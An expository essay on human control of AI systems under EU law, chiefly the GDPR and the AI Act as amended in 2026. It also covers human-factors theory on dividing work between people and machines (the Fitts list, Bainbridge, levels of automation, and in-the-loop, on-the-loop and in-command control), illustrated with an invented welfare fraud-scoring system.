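# Human control of AI systems in EU law and ethics guidance

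## The laws and guidelines that ask for human control

European Union law requires human control of AI systems, and guidance on AI ethics repeatedly calls for it. Broadly, people must be able to understand, correct and stop the AI systems they use, especially where a system affects somebody's rights or safety. The legal requirements come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which governs AI systems themselves. The guidance is extensive but not legally binding. Lawmakers and advisers mean several different things by control, and who has it in a particular case depends on which meaning is used.

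A public agency that pays welfare benefits might use an AI system to score each claim for suspected fraud. A caseworker sees the score and the file, then decides the claim. A supervisor monitors the system across thousands of claims and can switch it off. A ministry decided earlier to buy the system. Is the caseworker, the supervisor or the ministry in control?

There is a good argument that the caseworker has control, since no claim succeeds or fails without her decision. But she may have only a few minutes for each file and no way to find out why a score is high. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The supervisor can notice patterns that no caseworker could, such as high scores for people from one district, but he does not review individual claims and cannot help someone the agency has just turned down. The ministry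 has the broadest power, because it could have decided not to buy the system, but nobody there will ever open a file. The three may have enough control between them, or they may have too little even together.

The example is invented, but European agencies do use AI in this way. The European AI & Society Fund (2025) describes fraud-control algorithms in Denmark, which Amnesty International criticised as a form of mass surveillance, and a Dutch machine-learning algorithm that generated risk scores. Fortune (2024) reported that 15 organisations filed a court complaint in France in October 2024 over an algorithm that the benefits agency CNAF uses to look for undue payments. According to the Finnish Tax Administration, the Finnish agency Kela uses machine-learning methods against benefit abuse. Since 2023, Kela has also had software that picks out customers' income and assets from their bank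 statements.

The benefits example raises three questions that are best kept separate. The first is whether control means deciding each case, being able to step in, or having the power not to use the system at all. The second is what assumptions about people and machines underlie the arrangement. The agency has left the sorting to a machine and the judgement to a person, a division that resembles the Fitts list, a 1951 list of what people and machines are each better at. The third is which tasks should stay with people, and why. Some people might want a caseworker to decide because caseworkers catch mistakes, a reason that weakens as software improves. Others might want it even if the machine made fewer mistakes, because they think the state owes a claimant an answer from a human being.

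### The two laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers the processing of personal data with or without AI. Its main provision on human control is Article 22, which restricts decisions made about a person without real human involvement when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the benefits agency has to comply with both laws. The article is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The GDPR may change under a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend EU data protection rules. In July 2026 two parliamentary committees published a draft report on that proposal that backed simplification but sought to preserve strong safeguards, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July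 2026* (2026).

The AI Act sets rules by level of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows as a pyramid. The top level contains nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk AI systems are on the next level and are legal if the organisations behind them meet a long list of duties. One of these is human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to monitor, understand, override and stop the system while it is in use. The Act imposes only some transparency duties on the level below, and almost nothing on the lowest level, which includes most AI systems. One reason the Commission gives for these rules is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone who applied for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

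The European Commission's page *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarises two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product legislation in Annex I of the Act and needs a third-party assessment; lifts and medical devices are examples. Or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services.

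The benefits system very probably belongs in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list "singling them out for further inspections" among the harms that a faulty system could do to claimants. The exception for detecting financial fraud belongs to the neighbouring point on credit scoring, so a benefits agency cannot rely on it. The boundaries depend more on the wording of the list than on how similar the cases are. For example, the Commission does not count tax remission as a benefit, so a near-identical system that scored claims for tax relief would fall outside point 5(a).

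Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The agency cannot use this exemption because it excludes systems that profile people, and a fraud score built from facts about the claimant is profiling. Having a caseworker involved does not help the agency either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its summary of the draft guidelines that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. This reading seems right. If a person's presence were enough to remove a system from the high-risk class, the duty of human oversight would disappear wherever somebody was already nominally overseeing the system. One of the European Commission's examples is a ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists on paper, but in practice an algorithm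 sets the drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything.

The Act divides its duties mainly between two parties. The provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the ministry merely paid for a finished product that the agency runs, it is probably neither. If it commissioned the system and put it into service under the ministry's name, it is the provider. The caseworker and the supervisor are the staff through whom the agency meets its obligations, and are neither providers nor deployers themselves.

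### What binds and what advises

The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break them. The Commission's guidelines give its interpretation of the AI Act, but the Court of Justice of the European Union is free to interpret the Act differently. The classification guidelines are still drafts, and the consultation on them ran until July 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14.

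Harmonised standards, which fall between laws and guidelines, are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but the law presumes that a provider who follows them has met the corresponding requirement, which makes them the safest way to comply. Codes of practice under the Act carry no such presumption, and the recitals of the amending law of 2026 refer to their "limited legal effect".

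Ethics guidance has no legal force. The best-known European text is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission appointed. It lists "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The guidelines have had influence indirectly, through the preamble of the AI Act, which refers to them, and through much of the vocabulary people use to discuss human control. When a minister or a company promises to "keep a human in the loop", the promise may therefore rest on a legal duty, on somebody's interpretation of one, or on an ethical recommendation.

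### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. In 2026 the EU moved the dates that matter most for human control through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

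| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; enforcement of the AI literacy duty and the existing bans |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, for the uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
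| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Article 14 has been enacted, but in December 2026 it does not yet apply to any high-risk system. It may take even longer to apply to the benefits agency's system, because a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Under the recitals, the exemption covers a system's type and model, not each individual copy. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before December 2027, the ministry could buy another of the same unchanged model in 2028, and the agency could use it until August 2030 without meeting the Act's requirements for human oversight.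 The GDPR applies in the meantime.

The official reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards and the enforcement authorities were not ready. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, so providers had no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow. Many member states had also been slow to appoint their enforcement authorities.

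The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that the extra time will help. She considers the high-risk duties themselves excessive, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She has a point about the central duties, because the Omnibus changed neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. But for products under Annex I, it allows the Commission to limit the application of several requirements, including human oversight, where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

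The lawmakers went further with machinery and removed it from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The stated aim is to avoid overlap between the two laws while keeping a consistent level of protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake, and they complain that nobody yet knows how completely the safeguards for such a system will carry over. The worry about content is fair, but the worry about a gap in time is weaker, because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply to machinery when the Omnibus removed it, and other products under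 Annex I must now wait until the same day in 2028.

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers to attend to the AI literacy of their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. Article 4 originally required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The agency in the example must still do something to prepare its caseworkers for the fraud scores, but it no longer has to aim for a sufficient standard. Article 26 will impose a stricter duty on the same timetable as Article 14. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

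## The Fitts list and the division of work between people and machines

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. Before a caseworker can oversee a fraud score, for example, somebody has to decide that software will score the claim and a person will decide it. The best-known attempt to find general principles for function allocation is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air traffic control. Critics have attacked the list for more than sixty years, but designers still use it.

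### The 1951 report

The Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, was planning a new system of air traffic control and needed a programme of research on human abilities. Ten psychologists wrote one, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) began with four systems that the Board might build. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, machines would do everything while people watched and took over in an emergency. In the third, people would perform a few critical functions and leave most of the work to machines. In the fourth, people would keep most of the important tasks, with better displays and computers to help them.

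To help the Board choose, the psychologists compared what people and machines could do and summed up the comparison in eleven statements. The list is also called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
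| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

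Measurements support some of these entries. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin correcting the aircraft, far longer than an autopilot would need. The psychologists admitted that they had little more than informed opinion to support other entries.

The entries on induction and judgement matter most for AI. Fitts and colleagues used "inductive reasoning" to mean forming new principles from masses of data, and gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example. Nobody had built a machine that could do this. They used "judgement" to mean drawing on past experiences that resemble the present case but do not match it, as an experienced controller does in an emergency unlike any he has seen. They expected judgement to require people as long as engineers could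 not reduce every operation to a fixed procedure.

Read literally, the list suggests a simple rule: automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. The psychologists never laid down that rule. The closest they came was to observe that whoever decides to develop a machine for a job has usually decided already that it can do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person. They also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they compared people only with "present-day machines". Their report names several things that a comparison of abilities leaves out, including cost, training and the number of years a controller can last in the job. (Many controllers told them that fifteen was a lot.)

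Fitts came to think poorly of the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Others continued to use it, and as late as 1997 the list and its variants were still the technique practitioners used most.

### Objections and replies

Jordan, an early critic, accepted in 1963 that the facts in such lists were correct, but he rejected the comparison of people with machines. To rank a person against a machine, a designer must describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, capacity and rate of error. Once the description is exact, an engineer can generally build something that does better on it. People therefore eventually lose every comparison, and a designer who relies on comparisons will gradually remove them from the system. Jordan wanted designers to treat the two as complementary, with people supplying flexibility, machines supplying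 consistency, and each making up for what the other lacks.

Defenders of the list reply that it never described people as inferior machines. Most of the human column consists of abilities that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, and the report's foreword quotes a reviewer, Thomas Gordon, who warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour. This is true, but it may only postpone Jordan's conclusion. Fitts argued in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model from which engineers could presumably build a device. If engineers could not build it, that would show only that psychologists did not yet understand the function, so on this view the human column lists abilities that psychologists have not explained.

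Even Fitts assumed that engineers would have to explain how people perform a task before they could build a machine to do it. Engineers can now train a system on examples without that explanation. This makes Jordan's prediction more plausible. His remedy now seems less convincing, because it relied on people to supply the flexibility that machines lacked, and machines have since become much more flexible.

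Another objection concerns the work left to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process industries, such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over routine control. It argues that a designer who wants to eliminate operators still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks may have nothing in common except that the designer found them hard to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system, which people do badly when almost nothing goes wrong.

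An operator who only watches loses the skills needed to take over, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. She also questioned whether an unskilled person could do the monitoring. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, summarises her point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

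Fitts and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and they warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some of his skill in manual control. They proposed that machines monitor people instead. For instance, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Bainbridge's objection therefore applies to the literal rule but hardly to the rest of the 1951 report.

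Bainbridge also made an argument that the 1951 report does not answer. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for some decision, then asks a person to check the computer, it is unclear whose answer the company should accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task", because the person cannot follow the calculation in real time and can at most judge at some higher level whether the result is acceptable.

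Bainbridge's conclusion is probably too strong for cases where the person has information that the computer lacks. Although the caseworker in the benefits agency cannot recalculate a fraud score, she can read a doctor's letter that the software never received, which may explain why the claimant missed three appointments. If she has only the information that the software used, Bainbridge's argument holds, and the agency has little reason to expect her to improve on the score.

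Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to asking who does what, because this assumes that a machine can take over one part of the work without changing the rest. In their view, automation transforms what people do, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?"

Before the benefits agency bought the software, for example, a caseworker read each file with no particular suspicion. Now she searches high-scoring files for fraud and skims low-scoring ones. The software changed how she reads files, even though reading them is still her job.

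The Fitts list depends on comparing people with machines, but people work differently once they have the machine. If the agency tests the software against its caseworkers as they work today, it learns how the software compares with people who have never used it. The usual reply does not fix this problem, but it does give a reason to keep the list. Somebody must still decide whether to buy the software, and advice about how people and machines should work together does not settle that. Such advice is also too general to disprove easily by experiment, whereas the list gives an engineer a definite answer that could be shown to be wrong.

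The most ambitious defence of the list is no longer as a design method but as a scientific theory that predicts which tasks organisations will automate. Such a theory can leave out motivation, training and office politics if it captures the main pattern, which is that machines take over routine, predictable work while people keep diagnosis, planning and decisions. This pattern has held up well in aviation, robotics and cars. More detailed models tend to cover much less. One calculates how long an in-car system should wait between messages, using the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and it is doubtful whether even this works outside a laboratory.

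The Fitts list predicts roughly, but quite well, what organisations automate, though their decisions depend on more than whether people or machines perform better. Bainbridge mentions operations that remain manual because automating them would cost more than the product is worth, and risky systems that the public will not accept without a person in them. Predicting what organisations will automate also does not establish what they ought to automate, so a legislator cannot cite the list's predictive success as a reason for assigning a task to people or to machines. Whether European regulators have relied on the list is a separate question.

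### Levels and stages of automation

A list with two columns allows only two answers, and most real systems fall somewhere between them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, in which a computer may do more or less of the work. They proposed a scale of levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale did not tell designers how to use it, but according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that was never its purpose. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, gives a version with ten levels:

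| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
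| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any regard to the person |

The biggest practical difference is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system needs the caseworker's approval for each decision, so claims pile up if she falls ill and nobody replaces her. At level 6 the system decides claims unless she objects, so it continues to decide them in her absence.

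The benefits system is hard to place on the scale. If the screen recommends refusing a claim, the system is at level 4. If clicking on the recommendation also sends the refusal letter, it is at level 5. But the scale was designed for options and actions, and a score alone is only information about the claim. Strictly speaking, a system that shows only a score might be at level 1, which seems wrong for software that may influence every decision in the office.

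In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They intended the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, so it is closer to a design method than the original scale was.

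On this model, the benefits system has a level of automation at each of four stages. Acquisition is highly automated if the software collects the claimant's records itself, as Kela's software does when it picks out income and assets from bank statements. Analysis is also highly automated, because the software produces the score and the caseworker has no practical way to redo it. The caseworker makes the decision, with the software at level 4 at most. The level of automation at the last stage depends on the agency's other equipment, but in many offices a computer would issue the payment or the letter as soon as she entered her decision.

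The agency can truthfully tell a claimant that a person decided her case, but the decision is only one of the four stages. Before the caseworker decides, software has already selected many of the facts she sees and shown her a score for how suspicious they look. Moving the decision stage from level 4 to level 2 would not change that. To give the caseworker more influence, the agency might do better to change the analysis stage, for example by showing her which facts raised the score.

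Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in real workplaces. The four stages suggest an orderly sequence that a busy person may not follow. A caseworker with forty files may look at the score first, make up her mind, and only then turn to the facts. The stages are still useful for describing what the software does, but they are a less reliable description of how the caseworker works.

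Cummings defends the levels mainly as a vocabulary. She reports that engineers often see the human operator as a disturbance to design out of the system, and the levels gave them a way to discuss the alternatives. She proposes dividing work according to how uncertain each task is. Computers are better at keeping an aircraft stable, because this involves correcting small errors with good sensors. Following a procedure can also be automated if the computer can identify which one applies. When the situation is unfamiliar and information is missing, she would rely on people who have experience of things going wrong.

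One of her examples is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines in 2009. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport. Meanwhile, the aircraft's control system trimmed the plane, calculated the best glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain. A two-column list would record a human decision and a machine calculation, but not how much the captain's decision depended on a machine that could hold the glide while he made it.

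### The list in 2026

Several entries in the human column were out of date long before current AI. Databases store more than any person can remember, and search software finds the relevant parts. By the early 2010s, computers could beat people at some tests of face recognition and lip-reading. People kept their advantage in flexibility for longer, but AI agents can now work through a software task by trying one approach after another until one works. This is close to what Fitts and colleagues meant when they praised people for attempting many different solutions to the same problem.

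Of the statements in the 1951 Fitts list, the one that no machine could reason inductively has held up worst. Machine learning consists largely of drawing general patterns from masses of data. Fraud-scoring software does this in a modest way when developers train it on past claims to score new ones. It may score them badly or unfairly, but it is doing a kind of reasoning that the list assigned to people.

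Forming an original idea, as in the Einstein example, is a more demanding test. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

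A finished disproof is a piece of deduction, which the list already assigned to machines. But finding it requires an idea of what to try, and the rules of deduction do not supply one. Fitts and colleagues drew the same distinction when they credited Einstein's original idea to induction and many of the later refinements to deduction. Mathematicians do not usually work from empirical data, so finding the disproof was not induction in the narrow sense of the 1951 report. It is better evidence against the broader claim that original ideas have to come from people, which is now false.

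It is much harder to test whether people or machines have better judgement. Suppose a claimant's bank statement shows €600 from her brother. It could be income she should have declared, a gift, or the repayment of a loan, and the caseworker has to decide which after reading the file and perhaps telephoning the claimant. A current language model can read the same file, suggest what to ask, and recommend an answer with reasons.

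Mathematicians could check the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but nobody has a correct answer to check the €600 judgement against. If the agency scores the software by how often it agrees with experienced caseworkers, the software can match them but never score higher. If the agency counts successful appeals, it learns only about people who appeal. Fitts and colleagues discussed a version of this difficulty as "the criterion problem". Researchers can seldom measure a system's ultimate purpose, such as safety, so they have to measure substitutes. The choice of substitute may decide whether people or software come out better at judgement.

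The machine column is also dated. It describes machines that respond uniformly and can erase information completely. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developers cannot easily remove a single fact from it after training. An agency that replaced an old rule-based program with a language model would gain flexibility but lose some consistency.

If a designer applies the literal rule to the best current systems, most of the human column moves to the machines. Judgement stays with people for now, but largely because it is hard to show who is better at it. This leaves the caseworker in a weak position, because if the agency settled on a measure and the software did better, the rule would remove her from the decision. The rule would also give no reason to keep her if the two did equally well. Anyone who thinks she should decide regardless needs a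 reason that does not depend on her being better at it.

This argument has a practical limit. An internal model at OpenAI can show what machines are capable of, but the benefits agency has a different product, perhaps several years old, which may be much worse than a caseworker at anything except sorting files. The heading "Machines are better at" is too general for a purchasing decision. It was already too general in 1951, when the psychologists asked for research on how particular machines and people performed particular tasks.

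### How designers of nuclear control rooms divide the work

The nuclear industry still has to divide work formally between people and machines, and its regulators have begun to ask whether the old methods are good enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for function allocation is a report from 1983. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at the Commission, reviewed the methods for it in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. They found that many of the methods published since the 1983 report are qualitative and descriptive. They also suggest that the Fitts list may no longer have a role, because machines now rival or exceed people in some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Allocation may have to depend more on context and move along a continuum.

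According to *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, designers start by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, they have to divide the work between people and machines. As machines improve, complete automation will more often be achievable. There will then be more tasks that a machine could do but does not have to, and the two questions do not determine who should do them.

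For those tasks, designers can compare whole arrangements. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes up Roth and colleagues' view that function allocation means exploring trade-offs between alternatives, and adds job design, trust and ethics to what designers should weigh. The benefits agency could compare showing the caseworker the score before she reads the file with showing it afterwards. The Fitts list cannot distinguish between these versions because the tasks and abilities are the same in both. Showing the score afterwards would take longer, but it would let the caseworker form her own view first.

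Reactor designers have another option that appears in neither column. In large light water reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter, which prevents a runaway reaction without action by an operator or a control system. Other designs cool the reactor by natural circulation. Dickerson and colleagues point out that such cooling can still fail through human error, for instance if a maintenance worker leaves a valve closed. The idea also applies outside nuclear power. A ministry that paid a benefit to everyone regardless of income would not need a person or a machine to look for undeclared income.

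Some newer systems change the division of work while they are running. With adaptive automation, a computer might take over more tasks when an operator is overloaded and return them when the workload falls. Dickerson and colleagues report that the Commission's existing guidance is adequate for reviewing some parts of these systems, such as how they detect failures, but insufficient on what should trigger a change and on the operator's role as the division of work shifts.

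## What counts as human control

In the benefits agency, the caseworker, the supervisor and the ministry all have some power over the fraud-scoring system, so dividing the work between people and software does not settle who controls the result. EU guidance has terms for these different kinds of power. The official definitions are imprecise, and researchers have since tried to make them more precise. Others think a person's position matters less than whether she has the time and knowledge to do anything useful in it.

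### The three terms in the 2019 guidelines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its ethics guidelines in April 2019. The first of the seven requirements is human agency and oversight, which has two parts according to the Commission's official page about the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Agency means that AI should help people make informed decisions and support their fundamental rights. Oversight means that somebody watches over the system, which an organisation can arrange by keeping a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

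That page does not define the three terms. The definitions are in a footnote to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper with the same date:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system |
| Human on the loop | A person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitors its operation |
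| Human in command | A person can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it |

The Commission did not rank the three, and it warned that intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". A spam filter would be useless if somebody had to approve each deletion. According to the paper, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. An agency whose caseworkers have no time to check scores should therefore test the software more thoroughly before using it. This is sensible, but the paper does not specify how much extra testing would make up for a given loss of oversight.

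The definitions also overlap and leave gaps. The definition of "on the loop" does not include a power to intervene while the system is running, so a supervisor who could only watch would qualify as long as somebody could change the design. The power to override a single decision appears under "in command", although it seems to belong more to the supervisor than to the ministry.

The term "human in command" has a political origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, took up the subject in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (31 May 2017). Catelijne Muller, who was responsible for the opinion, said in the EESC's press release that being in command includes deciding whether, when and how to use AI in everyday life. In her view, this goes beyond technical control, and society should decide whether it wants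 AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions.

When the Commission announced in March 2018 that it would set up an expert group, Muller said the Commission had fully taken up the requests in the 2017 opinion, including one for a European code of ethics for AI, according to EU Reporter. The EESC (2019) repeated its call for a human-in-command approach in a position paper in January 2019, three months before the guidelines came out.

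The 2019 definition keeps the EESC's phrase but narrows its meaning somewhat. Muller asked whether society wanted AI to do a job at all. The definition covers deciding how to use a system "in any particular situation", which is a manager's decision. The head of the benefits agency would be in command in this sense if she suspended scoring for claims from a flooded town. Only the ministry or parliament could decide Muller's question of whether software should score benefit claimants.

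### In the loop and on the loop

The word "loop" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the process or the person's role in it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives two examples of jobs that computer scientists describe as "human in the loop". In the first, an annotator labels training examples that a learning system repeatedly selects because its predictions for them are the least certain. In the second, a manager can in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendations. The annotator helps build a system and may never affect any particular person's case. The manager could affect every applicant but might go for years without overriding a recommendation.

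Official descriptions of a human in the loop differ too. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, the human validates or corrects the system's suggestion before anything happens. The expert group's text refers only to a "capability for human intervention" in every decision cycle, which a person can have without ever using. The Commission dropped the word "capability" from its footnote, which makes the definition stricter, perhaps by accident.

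Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in a decision. A person is in the loop if the process could not produce a decision without her. She is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A required approval is a gate, even if the person gives it without thinking, while a limited time to veto is a switch. These are neighbouring steps on the older scale of levels of automation, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind.

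Their definition fits awkwardly with an overseer who watches carefully and rightly leaves every decision alone, because she makes no causal difference to any of them. Baum and Laux reply that her watching still matters because she would have stopped a bad decision. This seems correct, but a careful overseer who found nothing wrong and one who was not paying attention may leave identical records, so anyone who inspects the agency later may not be able to tell them apart.

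Human-on-the-loop control can take different forms, depending on when the person acts. In the synchronous form, the person monitors the system as it runs and can stop a decision before it takes effect. In the asynchronous form, the person reviews the system's work periodically, for example in a weekly audit, and can change only its later decisions. In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

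Anticipatory control resembles ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system can do. Baum and Laux count it as control only if the limits apply to a system in live use, suit the particular setting, and remain open to revision. They expect it to still work for AI agents that act too quickly or on too large a scale for anyone to correct as they go. Its weakness is that people can limit only behaviour they have thought of, and may discover the rest after it has done harm.

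Baum and Laux apply the scheme to a self-driving car. The car cannot change lanes until the driver confirms, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by itself, but she can override the choice, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but if she can adjust the settings beforehand, such as how sensitive the brakes are to obstacles, she has anticipatory control over it. The driver has a different kind of control over each function, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop.

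The same analysis applies to the benefits agency. The caseworker is in the loop for decisions on claims but not for the score, which the software produces without her. She is on the loop for scoring if she can get a wrong score corrected, but she has little control over scoring if she can only ignore the result.

The supervisor is on the loop. His control is asynchronous if he studies the week's figures after the letters have gone out. To give him synchronous control, the agency could hold each day's letters until the evening so that he could pull out any that looked wrong. He would review each decision hours after it was made but before it took effect, which is what matters to Baum and Laux. If no letter could leave without his signature, he would be in the loop.

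The ministry is harder to classify. It has anticipatory control if it sets rules for this system, such as a ban on using claimants' postcodes, and revises them each year based on the results. If it bought the software and never looked at it again, it is not on any loop. Baum and Laux cover only control over a system in use, so their scheme leaves out the decision to buy it. That is a good reason to keep "human in command" as a separate term, despite its loose definition.

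### How much the person contributes

A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every draft decision is in the loop, and so is one who spends an hour investigating each claim. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish such cases using an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot work out.

Chiodo and colleagues use the idea of an oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The theory does not specify how the oracle finds its answers. They treat the person as the oracle, without assuming that she is right, and look at how many of the computer's questions matter. A question matters only if different answers could lead to different results. For example, if the software will refuse a claim whatever the caseworker types,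 its question to her does not matter. They also exclude the power to halt the process, because halting produces no result.

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for human involvement. In trivial monitoring, the person gives the software no meaningful input and can only let it finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the person gives meaningful input once, at the very end, and that input is the result. In involved interaction, the software and the person pass the work back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of exchanges.

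A route planner can involve a driver in three ways. It might show her a single route to accept or reject, which is trivial monitoring. It might offer several routes and let her choose, which is endpoint action. Or she might use the planner interactively to work out the journey, including when to leave and how many stops to make.

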